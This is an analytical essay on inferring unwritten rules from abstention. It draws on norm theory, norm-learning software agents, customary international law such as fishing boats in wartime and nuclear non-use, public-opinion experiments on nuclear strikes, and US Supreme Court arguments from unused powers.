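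A third disagreement concerned the scope of a rule. Churchgoers who agree that men must uncover their heads may disagree about whether a baby boy may wear a bonnet. Dworkin argued that a rule consisting of shared practice cannot extend to cases where practice and opinion divide. Hart, writing about the rule judges use to identify valid law, replied that people can share a general test and still dispute what it requires in a particular case. But an observer who relies only on reactions has no evidence about whether the rule covers the bonnet until churchgoers encounter such a case.

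### Would people abstain if others didn't?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made the difference between convention and conviction part of her definition of a social norm. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she says that a social norm exists in a group if enough members know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. A preference that depends on such beliefs is a conditional preference.

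Her account provides a test for the apples. Would the villagers still leave them alone if they thought that other people picked them, or that nobody minded? Somebody who dislikes apples would, and so would somebody who is convinced that picking them is theft. A villager who only wants to do what everyone else does would start picking once the others did, but wouldn't care whether anybody minded. The villagers are following a social norm if they abstain only as long as they believe both that others abstain and that people would mind if they picked the apples.

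An observer can ask these questions without waiting for someone to break a rule. But people may be poor judges of what they would do, so it is better to change their beliefs and see how they act. In an experiment that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, participants divided money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or had thought right. When the two conflicted, what others had done better predicted how participants behaved. People may therefore stop abstaining when they discover that others are not abstaining, even if everyone still says the act is wrong.

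The test cannot separate moral conviction from distaste, because neither depends on what others do or think. It also counts someone who abstains only because the neighbours would make trouble as following a norm, whereas for Hart such a person sees the rule only from the outside. Hart also requires most of the group to conform, but Bicchieri allows a norm to exist even if nobody follows it, for example when everyone would comply if they expected others to, but no one expects that.

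### When nobody breaks the rule

Hart's best evidence of a rule, criticism of breaches, is missing when nobody breaks the rule. Since 1945, no government has had to decide whether to condemn a nuclear attack as a breach, excuse it or ignore it, so observers have had to rely on reactions to threats and plans. Hart noticed that laws forbid many people to do things they would never think of doing, and he found it hard to say what obedience means in such cases.

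Computer scientists encountered the problem when they designed software agents that had to learn the rules of a group they had just joined. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013) had agents learn from sanctions. They simulated a park in which agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few agents punish littering. A newcomer records what it sees, and the researchers assume that it can recognise shouting or head-shaking as a sanction. It looks back at the last few events before each sanction and calculates the share of these episodes in which each act or sequence of acts occurred. Any act or sequence whose share reaches a chosen threshold becomes a candidate prohibition. The newcomer then asks a neighbour whether the candidate is a rule.

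In a worked example, the newcomer has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three events before each. Eating and littering occur in all ten episodes, and moving in four. With a threshold of 50 percent, the program discards moving but keeps both littering and eating as candidates, because every agent that littered had also eaten. Counting how often agents ate without being sanctioned would help, but the program uses only the events before a sanction and relies on the neighbour to resolve the confusion between the two.

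The researchers first tested the method on 100 agents, of which 46 littered, 50 did not, and four did not litter and also punished littering. In a sample run, all the agents had identified the rule by step 91 when they could check only with the four punishers, and by step seven when they could check with any agent that already knew the rule.

In another test, 50 agents moved among four parks. Two agents punished littering and two punished eating. One park lost its last punisher at about step 463, and by step 560 no agent there held either rule. Some agents that knew the rules had left, and others had deleted the rules after seeing no more sanctions.

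An agent that deletes a rule because sanctions have stopped may be making a mistake. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions may stop because no punishers are left or because everybody has come to accept the rule. In the latter case, the agent may drop litter, be rebuked and learn the rule again. They also suggest that agents could test a suspected rule by breaking it. This does little harm in a simulated park, but it would be an unacceptable way to test for a rule against nuclear attack.

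The program also closely resembles Hart's outsider, who only connects deviations with hostility. It infers a rule from as few as four punishers in a hundred. Its only check on whether the other 96 think the punishment justified is to ask a neighbour who may have learnt of the rule in the same way. By Hart's standard, the four might be imposing their own preference on everyone else.

In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) describe a method they had devised several years earlier for groups that mostly comply with their rules. It does not rely on sanctions. Using a library of plans shared by the whole group, the program observes an agent's actions, infers its goal and plan, and generates all the other plans that lead from the same starting point to the same goal. It lists any act or situation that appears in those plans but that the agent avoided as a potential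 prohibition. It then removes anything the agent did from the list, because the basic method assumes that nobody breaks a rule.

One of their examples is a rule against passing through London on any journey. Suppose a traveller flies from Aberdeen to Paris by way of Amsterdam. Because she could have gone through London, the program lists London as possibly forbidden. If a later traveller changes planes in London, the program permanently removes it from the list, so a single breach can make the program miss a real rule.

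A second version of the method instead divides the number of times agents avoided something they could have done by the number of times they did it, and reports a prohibition if the ratio is above a threshold. If 18 travellers avoid London and two don't, the ratio is nine, so London stays on the list at a threshold of five. But this version lists anything nobody has ever done as a potential prohibition, even if nobody has had the opportunity to do it, and so treats mere non-practice as evidence of a rule.

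Oren and Meneguzzi report only one test, an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, and they give no figures for it. A new agent watched drivers who had to avoid certain places or manoeuvres, such as left turns. When all the drivers obeyed, the program identified what the rules prohibited and required. After only a few journeys, however, it also reported many obligations that did not exist. The version they tested was simpler than the one in the paper because it ignored the context in which a rule applies.

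Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues brought the two lines of research together in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2015). They observed that methods that learn from breaches fail where people typically comply, and that methods that learn from compliance fail where people typically don't, so they proposed a Bayesian method. Combining the evidence makes sense because people avoid many things, and a few rebukes can show which of these they also object to.

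When no rebukes are observed, the plan-based method has to assume that agents would otherwise have been willing to use the plans they avoided. Oren and Meneguzzi concede that their program does not yet account for some plans costing more than others. It therefore gives the same result for a driver who avoids a toll road to save money as for one legally banned from it.

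## The view that shared abstention is mostly self-interest

In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that when states seem to obey customary law, they are usually doing what serves their own interests. They assume that states pursue those interests rationally, and they deny that a sense of legal obligation has any further effect on what states do. Governments may say that they are respecting the law, but on this view they would have done the same without it. A long record of abstention is then evidence of states' interests rather than of a belief that they owed it to each other to abstain.

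### Four ways for interests to produce a pattern

Suppose two countries are at war, and neither navy seizes the other's fishing boats. The simplest explanation is a coincidence of interest. Each navy has more useful work for its ships and would leave the fishing boats alone whatever the other did.

The explanation might instead be coercion, if one navy is much stronger, has no use for the boats itself, and has threatened to shell the other's ports unless the other also leaves the boats alone. Goldsmith and Posner compare coercion to predatory pricing, in which a monopolist sells at a loss to ruin a small competitor. A strong state may likewise spend more to punish a weak one than the dispute is worth, because other weak states will then give in without a fight.

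Cooperation is different, because here both navies would like to take the boats. Each holds back only because the other would retaliate. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma: either side gains by cheating in any one round, but both do worse if both cheat. Let g be the gain from a single raid, and c the yearly benefit to each country of mutual restraint over mutual raiding. Let δ (delta) be the value today of a benefit of 1 due next year, which is lower if the government is impatient or expects the war to end soon. If one raid would end the restraint for good, it pays to hold back when

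c × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g

With a gain of 10 and a yearly benefit of 2, δ must be at least 0.83. A government that gives the future less weight than that will raid.

The last possibility is coordination, where each side wants to do whatever the other does and neither is tempted to cheat. For instance, the two navies might need a common signal to mark a fishing boat, and any lantern will do as long as both use the same kind.

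Each explanation implies a different response to a breach. If the boats aren't worth taking, a raid by one navy gives the other no reason to start raiding. If the navies are cooperating, the other will raid in return. A navy that abstains out of duty might protest but still leave the boats alone.

Goldsmith and Posner tested their theory on the rules about neutral shipping, diplomatic immunity, the capture of enemy ships, and jurisdiction over coastal waters. They concluded that most supposed customary rules reflected only a coincidence of interest, and attributed the rest to coercion or to repeated dealings between pairs of states. They doubted that the worldwide patterns of behaviour that lawyers cite as custom existed.

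### Fishing boats in wartime

One of the most famous judgments on custom concerns the capture of enemy ships. In April 1898, at the start of the Spanish-American War, American warships off Cuba captured two Spanish fishing vessels on their way home. The *Paquete Habana* had a crew of three and the *Lola* a crew of six. Both carried live fish, and neither crew knew of the war until the blockading squadron stopped them. A federal court in Florida condemned the vessels as prizes of war, and they sold at auction for $490 and $800.

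In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It traced the practice of sparing coastal fishermen to an order Henry IV of England gave his admirals in 1403, and held that the practice had gradually become a rule of international law.

Goldsmith and Posner argue that there was no rule for the navies to obey. A warship gains little from a small boat and a hold full of fish, and it must give up sailors to take the boat to port. The auction prices were so low that the government suggested the Supreme Court could not hear the appeals, because neither case involved more than $2,000. If navies would seldom have taken such boats anyway, centuries of sparing them are weak evidence of a rule, just as twenty abstentions from an unlikely act were in the earlier example.

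But the history in the court's opinion shows that navies sometimes did want the boats. A treaty of 1521 between the Emperor Charles V and Francis I of France records that fishermen did not dare go out for the herring season because of the war. France stopped sparing enemy fishermen in the late seventeenth century because, according to the French jurist Valin, its enemies habitually carried off French ones while their own fished in safety. In 1798 England ordered its navy to seize French and Dutch fishing boats. Fishermen were also trained seamen. England released some and later complained that France had put them to work in its war flotilla at Brest.

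A coincidence of interest therefore cannot explain the whole record, but cooperation explains more of it. French admiralty rules allowed an admiral to grant the enemy "fishing truces" as long as the enemy did the same for the French. In 1779 Louis XVI told his captains to leave English fishermen alone, hoping England would follow his example, and both navies spared the coastal fisheries during that war. When England began seizing French fishermen in the 1790s, the French Convention ordered a protest, to be followed by reprisals if England did not return the boats.

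One episode fits this account less well. After England resumed its seizures in January 1801, Napoleon's government accused it of violating the common law of civilised nations and announced that France would abstain from all reprisals. If France had been sparing English fishermen only to protect its own, it would have had no reason to continue once England started seizing them. However, France was much the weaker power at sea and may have expected to lose more boats than it took. France had presented the restraint as a matter of law, but when a new English government called off the seizures in March, it insisted that the freedom of fishing was "a simple concession", always subordinate to "the convenience of the moment".

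The U.S. Supreme Court thought that in the following hundred years the favour had become law. It found no case since Britain's orders of 1806 and 1810 in which any country had denied the exemption to honest coastal fishermen. But this record does little to help us choose between the explanations, because under all of them countries would leave the boats alone if they had no interest in taking them. The English jurist W. E. Hall, whom the court quoted, had observed that no state appeared to have "accorded them immunity under circumstances of inconvenience to itself".

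The exceptions to the rule also match the navies' interests. The rule does not protect fishermen who help the enemy, or any boat when military operations make its capture necessary. It also does not cover whalers and cod fleets, which were bigger businesses and employed many more seamen. A humane rule would draw much the same line, though, since the men in the small boats were the poor ones.

The best evidence is an exchange of telegrams from 1898. Just after the two captures, Admiral Sampson, who commanded the blockade, reported to Washington that the fishermen were excellent seamen who were liable to serve in the Spanish navy, where they would be valuable gunners. In this case an American commander had something to gain by detaining fishermen, and Sampson asked for authority to hold them as prisoners of war. The Navy Department replied that he could capture those who tried to run the blockade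 and detain any who seemed likely to help the enemy.

The court inferred from the request that Sampson did not think he could arrest peaceful fishermen without an express order. That is a fair reading, and an exchange like this is better evidence of a rule than decades in which nobody wanted the boats. But the reply gave the admiral so much latitude that it is hard to say how much, if at all, the rule restricted the navy. Chief Justice Fuller, who dissented, thought the exemption was an act of grace that the president could withdraw.

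### Law that works through self-interest

George Norman and Joel Trachtman, who shared Goldsmith and Posner's assumption that states are rational, objected in 2005 that the theory rests on a false choice between law and self-interest. A rule may affect a state's behaviour through its interests, by changing what the state stands to gain or lose by an act. If one assumes that only interests move states, and defines law as separate from interests, it follows trivially that law has no effect on what states do.

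Norman and Trachtman modelled custom as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among many states. In their model, compliance depends partly on how patient states are, how often they deal with one another, how many are involved and how easily they can detect a breach. Extending the earlier example shows why the number of states can matter. If a raid on one neighbour led five countries each to withdraw a benefit worth 2 a year, the raider would lose 10 a year, and holding back would be worthwhile whenever δ was at least 0.5, instead of 0.83. But four of those countries have lost nothing from the raid, and they would have to find out about it and be willing to accept a loss in order to respond. Goldsmith and Posner's scepticism about worldwide custom amounts to doubt that uninjured states would do this.

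*Saving Customary International Law*, by Andrew Guzman, presents a general rational choice theory of custom. Guzman argues that a state that breaks a rule may suffer retaliation, lose the benefit of the other side's compliance, or damage its reputation for keeping its obligations, which makes future partners more wary. These consequences follow only if other states regard the rule as law. Opinio juris therefore has a practical role in Guzman's theory, but it mainly concerns what other states believe, not the private conviction of the state that abstains. Edward Swaine had also defended the rationality of custom in 2002.

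Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten add a motive that does not depend on punishment. *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law* quotes them as saying that a state may comply because its own defection would set a precedent and so weaken a cooperative norm it values. A country with many fishermen might leave an enemy's fishing boats alone, even in a war it is sure to win, so that navies do not get used to seizing such boats.

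These arguments show how a rule could restrain a selfish state, but not that any particular rule has done so. Proof that a state abstained to avoid harm to itself does not rule out a legal rule, because the rule may be the reason the harm would follow. An observer should therefore look at what would cause the harm. An enemy whose fishermen have been seized will probably retaliate whether or not a rule forbids the seizure. If a distant country that has lost nothing calls off a trade deal because the seizure was illegal, the rule has contributed to the harm.

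### Why the court could not find a legal conviction

Nuclear weapons are a better test than fishing boats, because triviality cannot explain why states refrain from using them. In the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons case, one group of states attributed non-use to a conviction that use was illegal, and another said that no situation justifying use had arisen. The second group relied on the policy of deterrence, under which states stand ready to use the weapons against an attack that threatens their vital security interests.

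In Goldsmith and Posner's terms, the nuclear powers were describing a coincidence of interest, in which each had its own reasons not to start a nuclear war and none needed a rule.

The court chose neither explanation. It declined to judge the policy of deterrence but noted that several states had followed it for most of the Cold War and still did. Because states were so divided, the court found no opinio juris. This means only that the side claiming a rule had not proved it, not that the nuclear powers had held back out of prudence.

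The nuclear powers' denials are good evidence of their legal position but weaker evidence of why they abstained. Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the weapons might be used, so a government whose leaders privately thought nuclear use was forbidden would still have a strong reason to say it was allowed. In applying customary law, the court was looking for states' public positions, so it could hardly disregard the denials. A historian who wants to know what restrained a president has more reason to discount them.

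The court also looked beyond the record of non-use for evidence that states believed the law prohibited using nuclear weapons. Several treaties bar the weapons from particular regions, and in 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These promises cover the cases that mutual deterrence explains least well. But all except China made an exception for an attack carried out in alliance with a nuclear state. The court noted that the parties to the Latin American and South Pacific treaties had not objected when nuclear powers reserved a right to use the weapons. Those parties were in the regions concerned and knew about the reservations, so their silence is more significant than a distant state's would be.

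Since 1961 the UN General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Many states had voted against these resolutions or abstained, and the court found that the resolutions expressed deep concern but did not establish opinio juris. It added that the first resolution had based the illegality of using nuclear weapons on older, general rules of war, which would have been unnecessary if a specific ban had existed. The divided votes are a better reason for the court's finding than this inference, which seems weak because lawyers often justify an established rule by citing the principles behind it.

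Although the judges found no specific ban on nuclear weapons, they held that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The president's casting vote broke a seven-to-seven tie on this holding, which left open whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. A government might therefore refrain from a nuclear strike because of the general duty to spare civilians, without accepting a rule specific to nuclear weapons. Judge Jennings had raised a similar difficulty about the UN Charter in *Nicaragua*.

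### Taboo or tradition

Political scientists who study nuclear non-use do not have to show that a legal rule exists. Tannenwald's taboo is a moral prohibition, so it could have restrained American leaders even while their lawyers told the court that no law did. In her account, the taboo affects which options leaders are willing to consider and what they think a civilised country does, besides adding a drawback to nuclear use.

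T. V. Paul argues in *Taboo or tradition* that the word "taboo" is too strong, since nuclear powers have planned for nuclear use and threatened countries that had no nuclear weapons. Paul prefers to call it a tradition of non-use. Leaders who might have used the bomb against a weaker enemy worried about their country's reputation and the precedent they would set. Each time they held back, people came to expect restraint more strongly, so a future leader had more to lose by using the bomb. Paul thinks the tradition does restrain governments, but that a government might break it if it wanted something badly enough.

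Paul's explanation is close to that of Guzman and of Verdier and Voeten, since a selfish government would take both reputation and precedent into account. It also helps to explain restraint towards countries that could not retaliate. If a nuclear strike became useful enough, Paul's tradition should give way, whereas Tannenwald's taboo should hold if people really regard nuclear use as unthinkable.

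### Making the bomb more useful

Researchers have had few chances to observe this in governments, so since about 2010 they have asked members of the public about imaginary wars. As Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains, the experiments rest on the idea that if something is taboo, changing people's view of its costs and benefits should not easily change their belief that it is wrong. The researchers give randomly chosen groups the same story with different military stakes. If support for a nuclear strike stays flat as the military advantage grows, people are treating a strike as forbidden, but if support rises, at least some of them are taking that advantage into account.

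In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino told a national sample of American adults that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and asked whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the group. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both strikes.

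When a nuclear strike and a conventional strike were equally likely to work, just under a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half did. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and that people decided mainly by military usefulness. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use the weapons against the United States or its allies. This concern seems closer to Paul's idea of a tradition than to Tannenwald's idea of a taboo.

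When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, four-fifths of the respondents turned down the nuclear one, so they did treat nuclear weapons as different. The increase in support as the nuclear strike became more effective shows only that this aversion was not absolute for everyone. If four people in ten would refuse however useful the bomb was, and the other six would accept it once it was useful enough, average support would still rise with its usefulness. The increase is also compatible with a rule that has exceptions, just as many people think it wrong to break into a house but would do it to rescue a child from a fire.

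Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017. According to Washington Monthly, they gave three nationally representative groups of Americans mock news stories about a war with Iran that resembled the last months of the war with Japan. The United States could continue a ground war in which 20,000 of its soldiers were expected to die, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. In one group, about 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground war. In another, about 48 percent preferred a nuclear strike expected to kill two million. In the third, about 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

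The comparison between the conventional and nuclear attacks that would each kill 100,000 people comes closest to isolating a rule about the weapon itself. Both attacks promised the same military benefit, yet support was about 11 percentage points lower for the nuclear attack. This suggests some specific aversion to nuclear weapons, though respondents may also have been thinking of fallout or future retaliation. The small difference in support between attacks killing 100,000 and two million people is more troubling, because someone carefully weighing costs against benefits should have cared a great deal about another 1.9 million deaths.

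*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extended the Iranian scenario in an online survey of 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. The researchers varied the number of American troops expected to die if the ground war continued: 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000. Another version mentioned no military deaths, only political tension and public opposition at home. America would win the war with or without the nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. In most versions, the strike would reduce further American losses to zero.

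People became more willing to use the bomb as the expected American losses rose, including some who opposed nuclear weapons. Support for the larger strike was significant even when only 100 American deaths were expected. Support was lower when the story did not mention troop deaths, as the researchers had predicted, but they added that version about five weeks after the others, which makes the comparison a little less secure. The participants were paid volunteers balanced by sex and party, not a random sample of the population.

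One comparison is hard to explain by either a rule or a calculation. In one version, the nuclear strike cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to none, and in another, from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers, so someone strictly calculating lives saved should value them equally, while someone who regards nuclear use as forbidden should reject both. But support was lower when 12,000 soldiers would still die. The researchers attribute this to people feeling that each additional life matters less when many are already at risk.

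They also asked everyone to choose again among the ground war, a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million. They had expected the smaller bomb to gain support because it would look merciful compared with the larger one. They conclude that people appalled by a nuclear strike may come to accept it as a lesser evil. Adding a worse option does not make the smaller bomb more lawful or more useful. If leaders think this way too, their abstention on one occasion may have depended partly on which plans their generals presented.

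### Would other countries object?

Paul and Guzman both hold that outsiders' opinion of a breach matters, because a government that expects no disapproval has no reputation to protect. American officials assumed early on that foreign opinion would be hostile. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably support their government in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just.

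Schwartz (2024) challenges this assumption with survey experiments in the United States and India that varied only which country used a nuclear weapon. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group's buried nuclear laboratory. According to Schwartz's account in Lawfare, people were no less supportive of an attack by an allied or partner country than of one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by foreign countries.

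This suggests that a government using nuclear weapons might meet less outrage in friendly countries than the theory of a taboo implies. But the respondents were judging attacks by friendly countries on targets without nuclear weapons, and opinion might be quite different if the attacker were a rival or the victim could strike back. Even where support was highest, nearly half the respondents did not support the attack, and a determined minority could still make an ally's government very uncomfortable.

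### Voters and governments

A survey of citizens cannot directly show which legal rules bind a state. The participants are not asked what international law requires, and someone can prefer a nuclear strike and still think it illegal. The opinions that matter for custom are those of governments, and the public affects custom only by putting pressure on them.

The imaginary wars also leave out much of what makes a real decision hard. Respondents can read in a news story that one bomb will end the war, an assurance no general could give a president. They do not have to deal with allies, and they face no consequences for being wrong. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that earlier experiments used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, so they built theirs around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. In so polarised an election, however, it is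 difficult to separate people's views of the weapons from their views of the candidate.

A survey's questions may influence what respondents consider. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iranian survey for a study published in 2020, they found more concern for civilians when the questions raised law and ethics. A president would normally hear from lawyers before ordering a strike, so a survey that never mentions the law may underestimate its influence. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, makes a broader criticism. It accepts that surveys have produced impressive, if contested, evidence that norms have a limited effect on public attitudes, but argues that theoretical problems make this research less useful for explaining why states have not used nuclear weapons or predicting whether they will.

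If the surveys are roughly right about the public, the restraint of governments is harder to explain. Fear of an outraged electorate would not have held back a president who could expect half the country to approve of a nuclear strike. Whenever a strike would have been useful, something else must have prevented it, such as fear of escalation, concern about precedent or a conviction that nuclear use was wrong.

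Evidence about leaders is scarcer. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in situations designed to test them. They had more relevant experience than survey respondents and faced an opposing team. But they gave several reasons for holding back, and fear of escalation would usually have led to the same move as moral revulsion.

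## The view that leaving an attractive power unused is itself evidence

Self-interest can also be a reason to infer a rule, because officials usually like having and using power. If a power would have been useful to them and seemed available, but they never used it, they may well have thought they did not have it. Some American judges reason this way about agencies, presidents and Congress, treating decades of restraint as evidence that a power does not exist.

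The rule in these cases limits legal authority, whereas rules about fishing boats or nuclear weapons would be duties that states owe one another. States help to create a customary rule by accepting it, but an agency that has wrongly believed for fifty years that a statute denies it a power still has that power. The judges therefore need two inferences, one from the non-use to what the officials believed, and another from that belief to what the law is. The second is reasonable if the officials knew the statute well or worked with it when it was new.

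### A candy maker in Illinois

Judges still quote the U.S. Supreme Court's version of the argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). Bunte Brothers made candy in Illinois and sold some of it there in "break and take" packages, in which the amount a buyer received depended on chance. The Federal Trade Commission had barred some 120 of Bunte's competitors from selling such packages across state lines. It then ordered Bunte to stop its Illinois sales of them because they put out-of-state manufacturers at a disadvantage. The statute gave the commission power over unfair methods of competition "in commerce", which meant commerce between states.

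The court ruled for Bunte. Justice Frankfurter relied mainly on the statute's wording and on the danger of giving a federal agency control over countless local businesses. He also observed that the commission had gone a quarter of a century without claiming this power. He conceded that a power Congress has granted cannot "evaporate" through disuse, but he treated the silence of officials "who presumably would be alert to exercise it" as evidence of whether Congress had granted it at all.

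The commission seems to have wanted the power, since in 1935 it asked Congress, unsuccessfully, for authority over transactions "affecting" interstate commerce. It also had a legal argument available, because throughout the commission's existence another federal agency had controlled some local railway rates on the ground that they discriminated against interstate traffic.

Justice Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, disputed the record of non-use. The commission's lawyers had argued for some control over local business as early as 1921, and a court had given the idea some support in 1926. The majority replied that the commission had made no finding in the 1921 case to support such a claim, and that the 1926 case concerned a quite different kind of authority. Douglas added that even real non-use would prove nothing, since officials have many practical reasons to put off using a power,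 and that the request to Congress showed only that there were doubts about the law.

He was right that asking for a power is not an admission of lacking it. Someone who is fairly sure she owns a strip of garden may still ask her neighbour to sign a paper saying so. But the request is much better evidence than the 25 years of silence, because it shows that the commission wanted the power and was unsure whether it had it, while silence alone shows neither.

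### From agencies to Congress

*Debunking Antinovelty* (Litman, 2017) traces how judges came to apply similar reasoning to Congress. In 1992 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that told state legislatures how to deal with radioactive waste, and remarked in passing that the provision seemed unique. Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, the Court used a federal law's novelty as an argument against it.

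The law at issue in *Printz* required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. The court held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. Justice Scalia wrote that if early Congresses had "avoided use of this highly attractive power", this was a reason to think they believed they lacked it. He wrote that Congress had avoided it for almost two centuries, until very recently.

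The court had some evidence that the power was attractive. Early Congresses were willing to use state officials and had repeatedly given duties to state judges. In 1789 the new federal government needed somewhere to keep its prisoners, so Congress recommended that the states hold them in their jails and offered fifty cents a month for each one. When Georgia refused, Congress told the federal marshal to rent a jail. The government plainly wanted the states' help, and it took a more troublesome course when asking failed. This one episode is better evidence of a rule against commanding state officials than many years in which Congress had no use for them.

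The record was less consistent than Scalia's summary suggests. The court had to explain away a late nineteenth-century statute, which it said did not state a command, and a military draft law, which it said was not coercive. An observer who reclassifies each apparent exception can make almost any record look consistent.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the court used stronger language, with less evidence that the unused power had been attractive. Congress had created the board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members, and only for good cause. The President could dismiss the commissioners only for good cause. The court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. It called the lack of historical precedent "perhaps the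 most telling indication" of the problem.

Congress had supposedly never given officials this double protection. It could hardly have done so before it began creating independent commissions in the late nineteenth century, so the relevant record was little more than a century long. Nor is it obvious why earlier Congresses would have wanted a second layer, since one already made it hard for a president to interfere. Justice Breyer, dissenting, listed hundreds of officials who he believed already had two layers. The majority answered that it knew of only a few isolated positions that might be comparable. Litman notes that in a 1999 case the court had stopped requiring the unused power to be "highly attractive". Without that requirement, the argument no longer has the premise that made non-use surprising.

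### Power plants

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) again concerned an agency's powers. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency had set limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, based partly on the assumption that the industry would generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sun. It relied on a 1970 provision that lets it base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The court held that the provision did not clearly authorise such a large change, and quoted the sentence from *Bunte* about officials alert to their powers.

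The majority said that in about fifty years the agency had never used the provision to move a whole industry from one kind of plant to another. The dissenters pointed to a 2005 rule that let power plants trade permits to emit mercury. The majority said that rule was different because the agency had based the total emissions allowed on equipment the plants could install. Congress had also repeatedly declined to pass laws to set up a similar programme for carbon.

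However, the fifty-year figure is misleading. The provision covers only pollutants that the main parts of the Clean Air Act leave out, and the agency had used it just a handful of times. Carbon dioxide was the obvious reason to restructure the industry, and the Supreme Court did not settle that the act covers greenhouse gases until 2007. The agency therefore had both a strong motive and a clear opportunity for only eight years before it claimed the power. Congress's refusals are not much help either, because they show what later Congresses wanted, not what the agency thought the 1970 law allowed.

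### Tariffs

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the argument its most prominent test in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. He then imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10 percent on most goods from China, and later at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the court held, six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs.

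All six justices in the majority joined a passage, citing *Bunte*, that says no president had ever found the power in the act and calls this "strong evidence" against it. Three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also joined a longer passage on the subject. Presidents had regularly used the act for other purposes, such as blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, and had used other statutes to put tariffs on goods from car tyres to washing machines. Justice Kagan, writing for the other three, counted eight presidents between 1977 and 2024 who had the chance to use the act for tariffs but did not.

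Non-use was only a supporting argument. The majority relied more on the government's failure to name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax, though Congress often gives agencies power to regulate. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Kagan combined the act's nine verbs and eleven objects into 99 possible actions and found that, apart from the one in dispute, none raised revenue. The six justices would probably have reached the same result if the act had been passed only a year before the case.

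Gorsuch noted that since 1990 presidents had declared about one and a half new emergencies a year under the act, which makes roughly fifty by the end of 2024. Most of these are weak evidence, because tariffs would have been little use against targets such as warlords. The tariffs that presidents imposed under other statutes are better evidence. Those statutes variously require investigations, public hearings and reports, or limit a tariff's rate and duration. One allows tariffs of no more than 15 percent, for up to 150 days. A president who thought that the emergency act allowed any tariff for any length of time had a good reason to use it instead.

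Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, answered that recent presidents had not often faced an emergency that tariffs would help to solve. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and a surge in cheap washing machine imports would hardly qualify. He said that Congress had not written the act as a "use-it-or-lose-it" authority. He also had a precedent of sorts in President Nixon's 1971 surcharge of 10 percent on most imports, which an appeal court upheld in 1975 under an older statute that also used the words "regulate" and "importation". Congress reused those words in the act two years later. The majority replied that Nixon had originally invoked different statutes, and that his lawyers turned to this older one only after importers sued.

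Kagan wrote that, as far as anyone had suggested, none of the eight presidents had even considered using the act for tariffs. But one of them, Trump, announced in May 2019, during his first term, that he was invoking it to put a 5 percent tariff on all Mexican goods. He dropped the plan the following month, after reaching an agreement with Mexico on migration. No tariff took effect, so it remains true that none of the eight imposed one under the act. But Trump had publicly claimed the power, so his abstention cannot be evidence that he thought he lacked it.

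### Other reasons to leave a power unused

Litman thinks courts should stop treating a federal statute's novelty as evidence that it violates the constitutional division of powers. To infer a limit from what Congress has not done, one must assume that Congress reliably uses its powers fully. It does not, because a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and usually the President, and most ideas fail along the way. Congress also legislates in response to events, and it may never have thought of a given measure.

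Barrett made a similar objection in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), where the court upheld a federal law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders. Since 2022, judges had been testing gun laws against the country's historical tradition of regulation. Barrett warned that judges who demanded too close a match would be assuming that founding-era legislatures had regulated guns as much as they were entitled to. She, too, called this a "use it or lose it" view of authority. A legislature in 1791 might have lacked such a law simply because few of its members worried about domestic violence.

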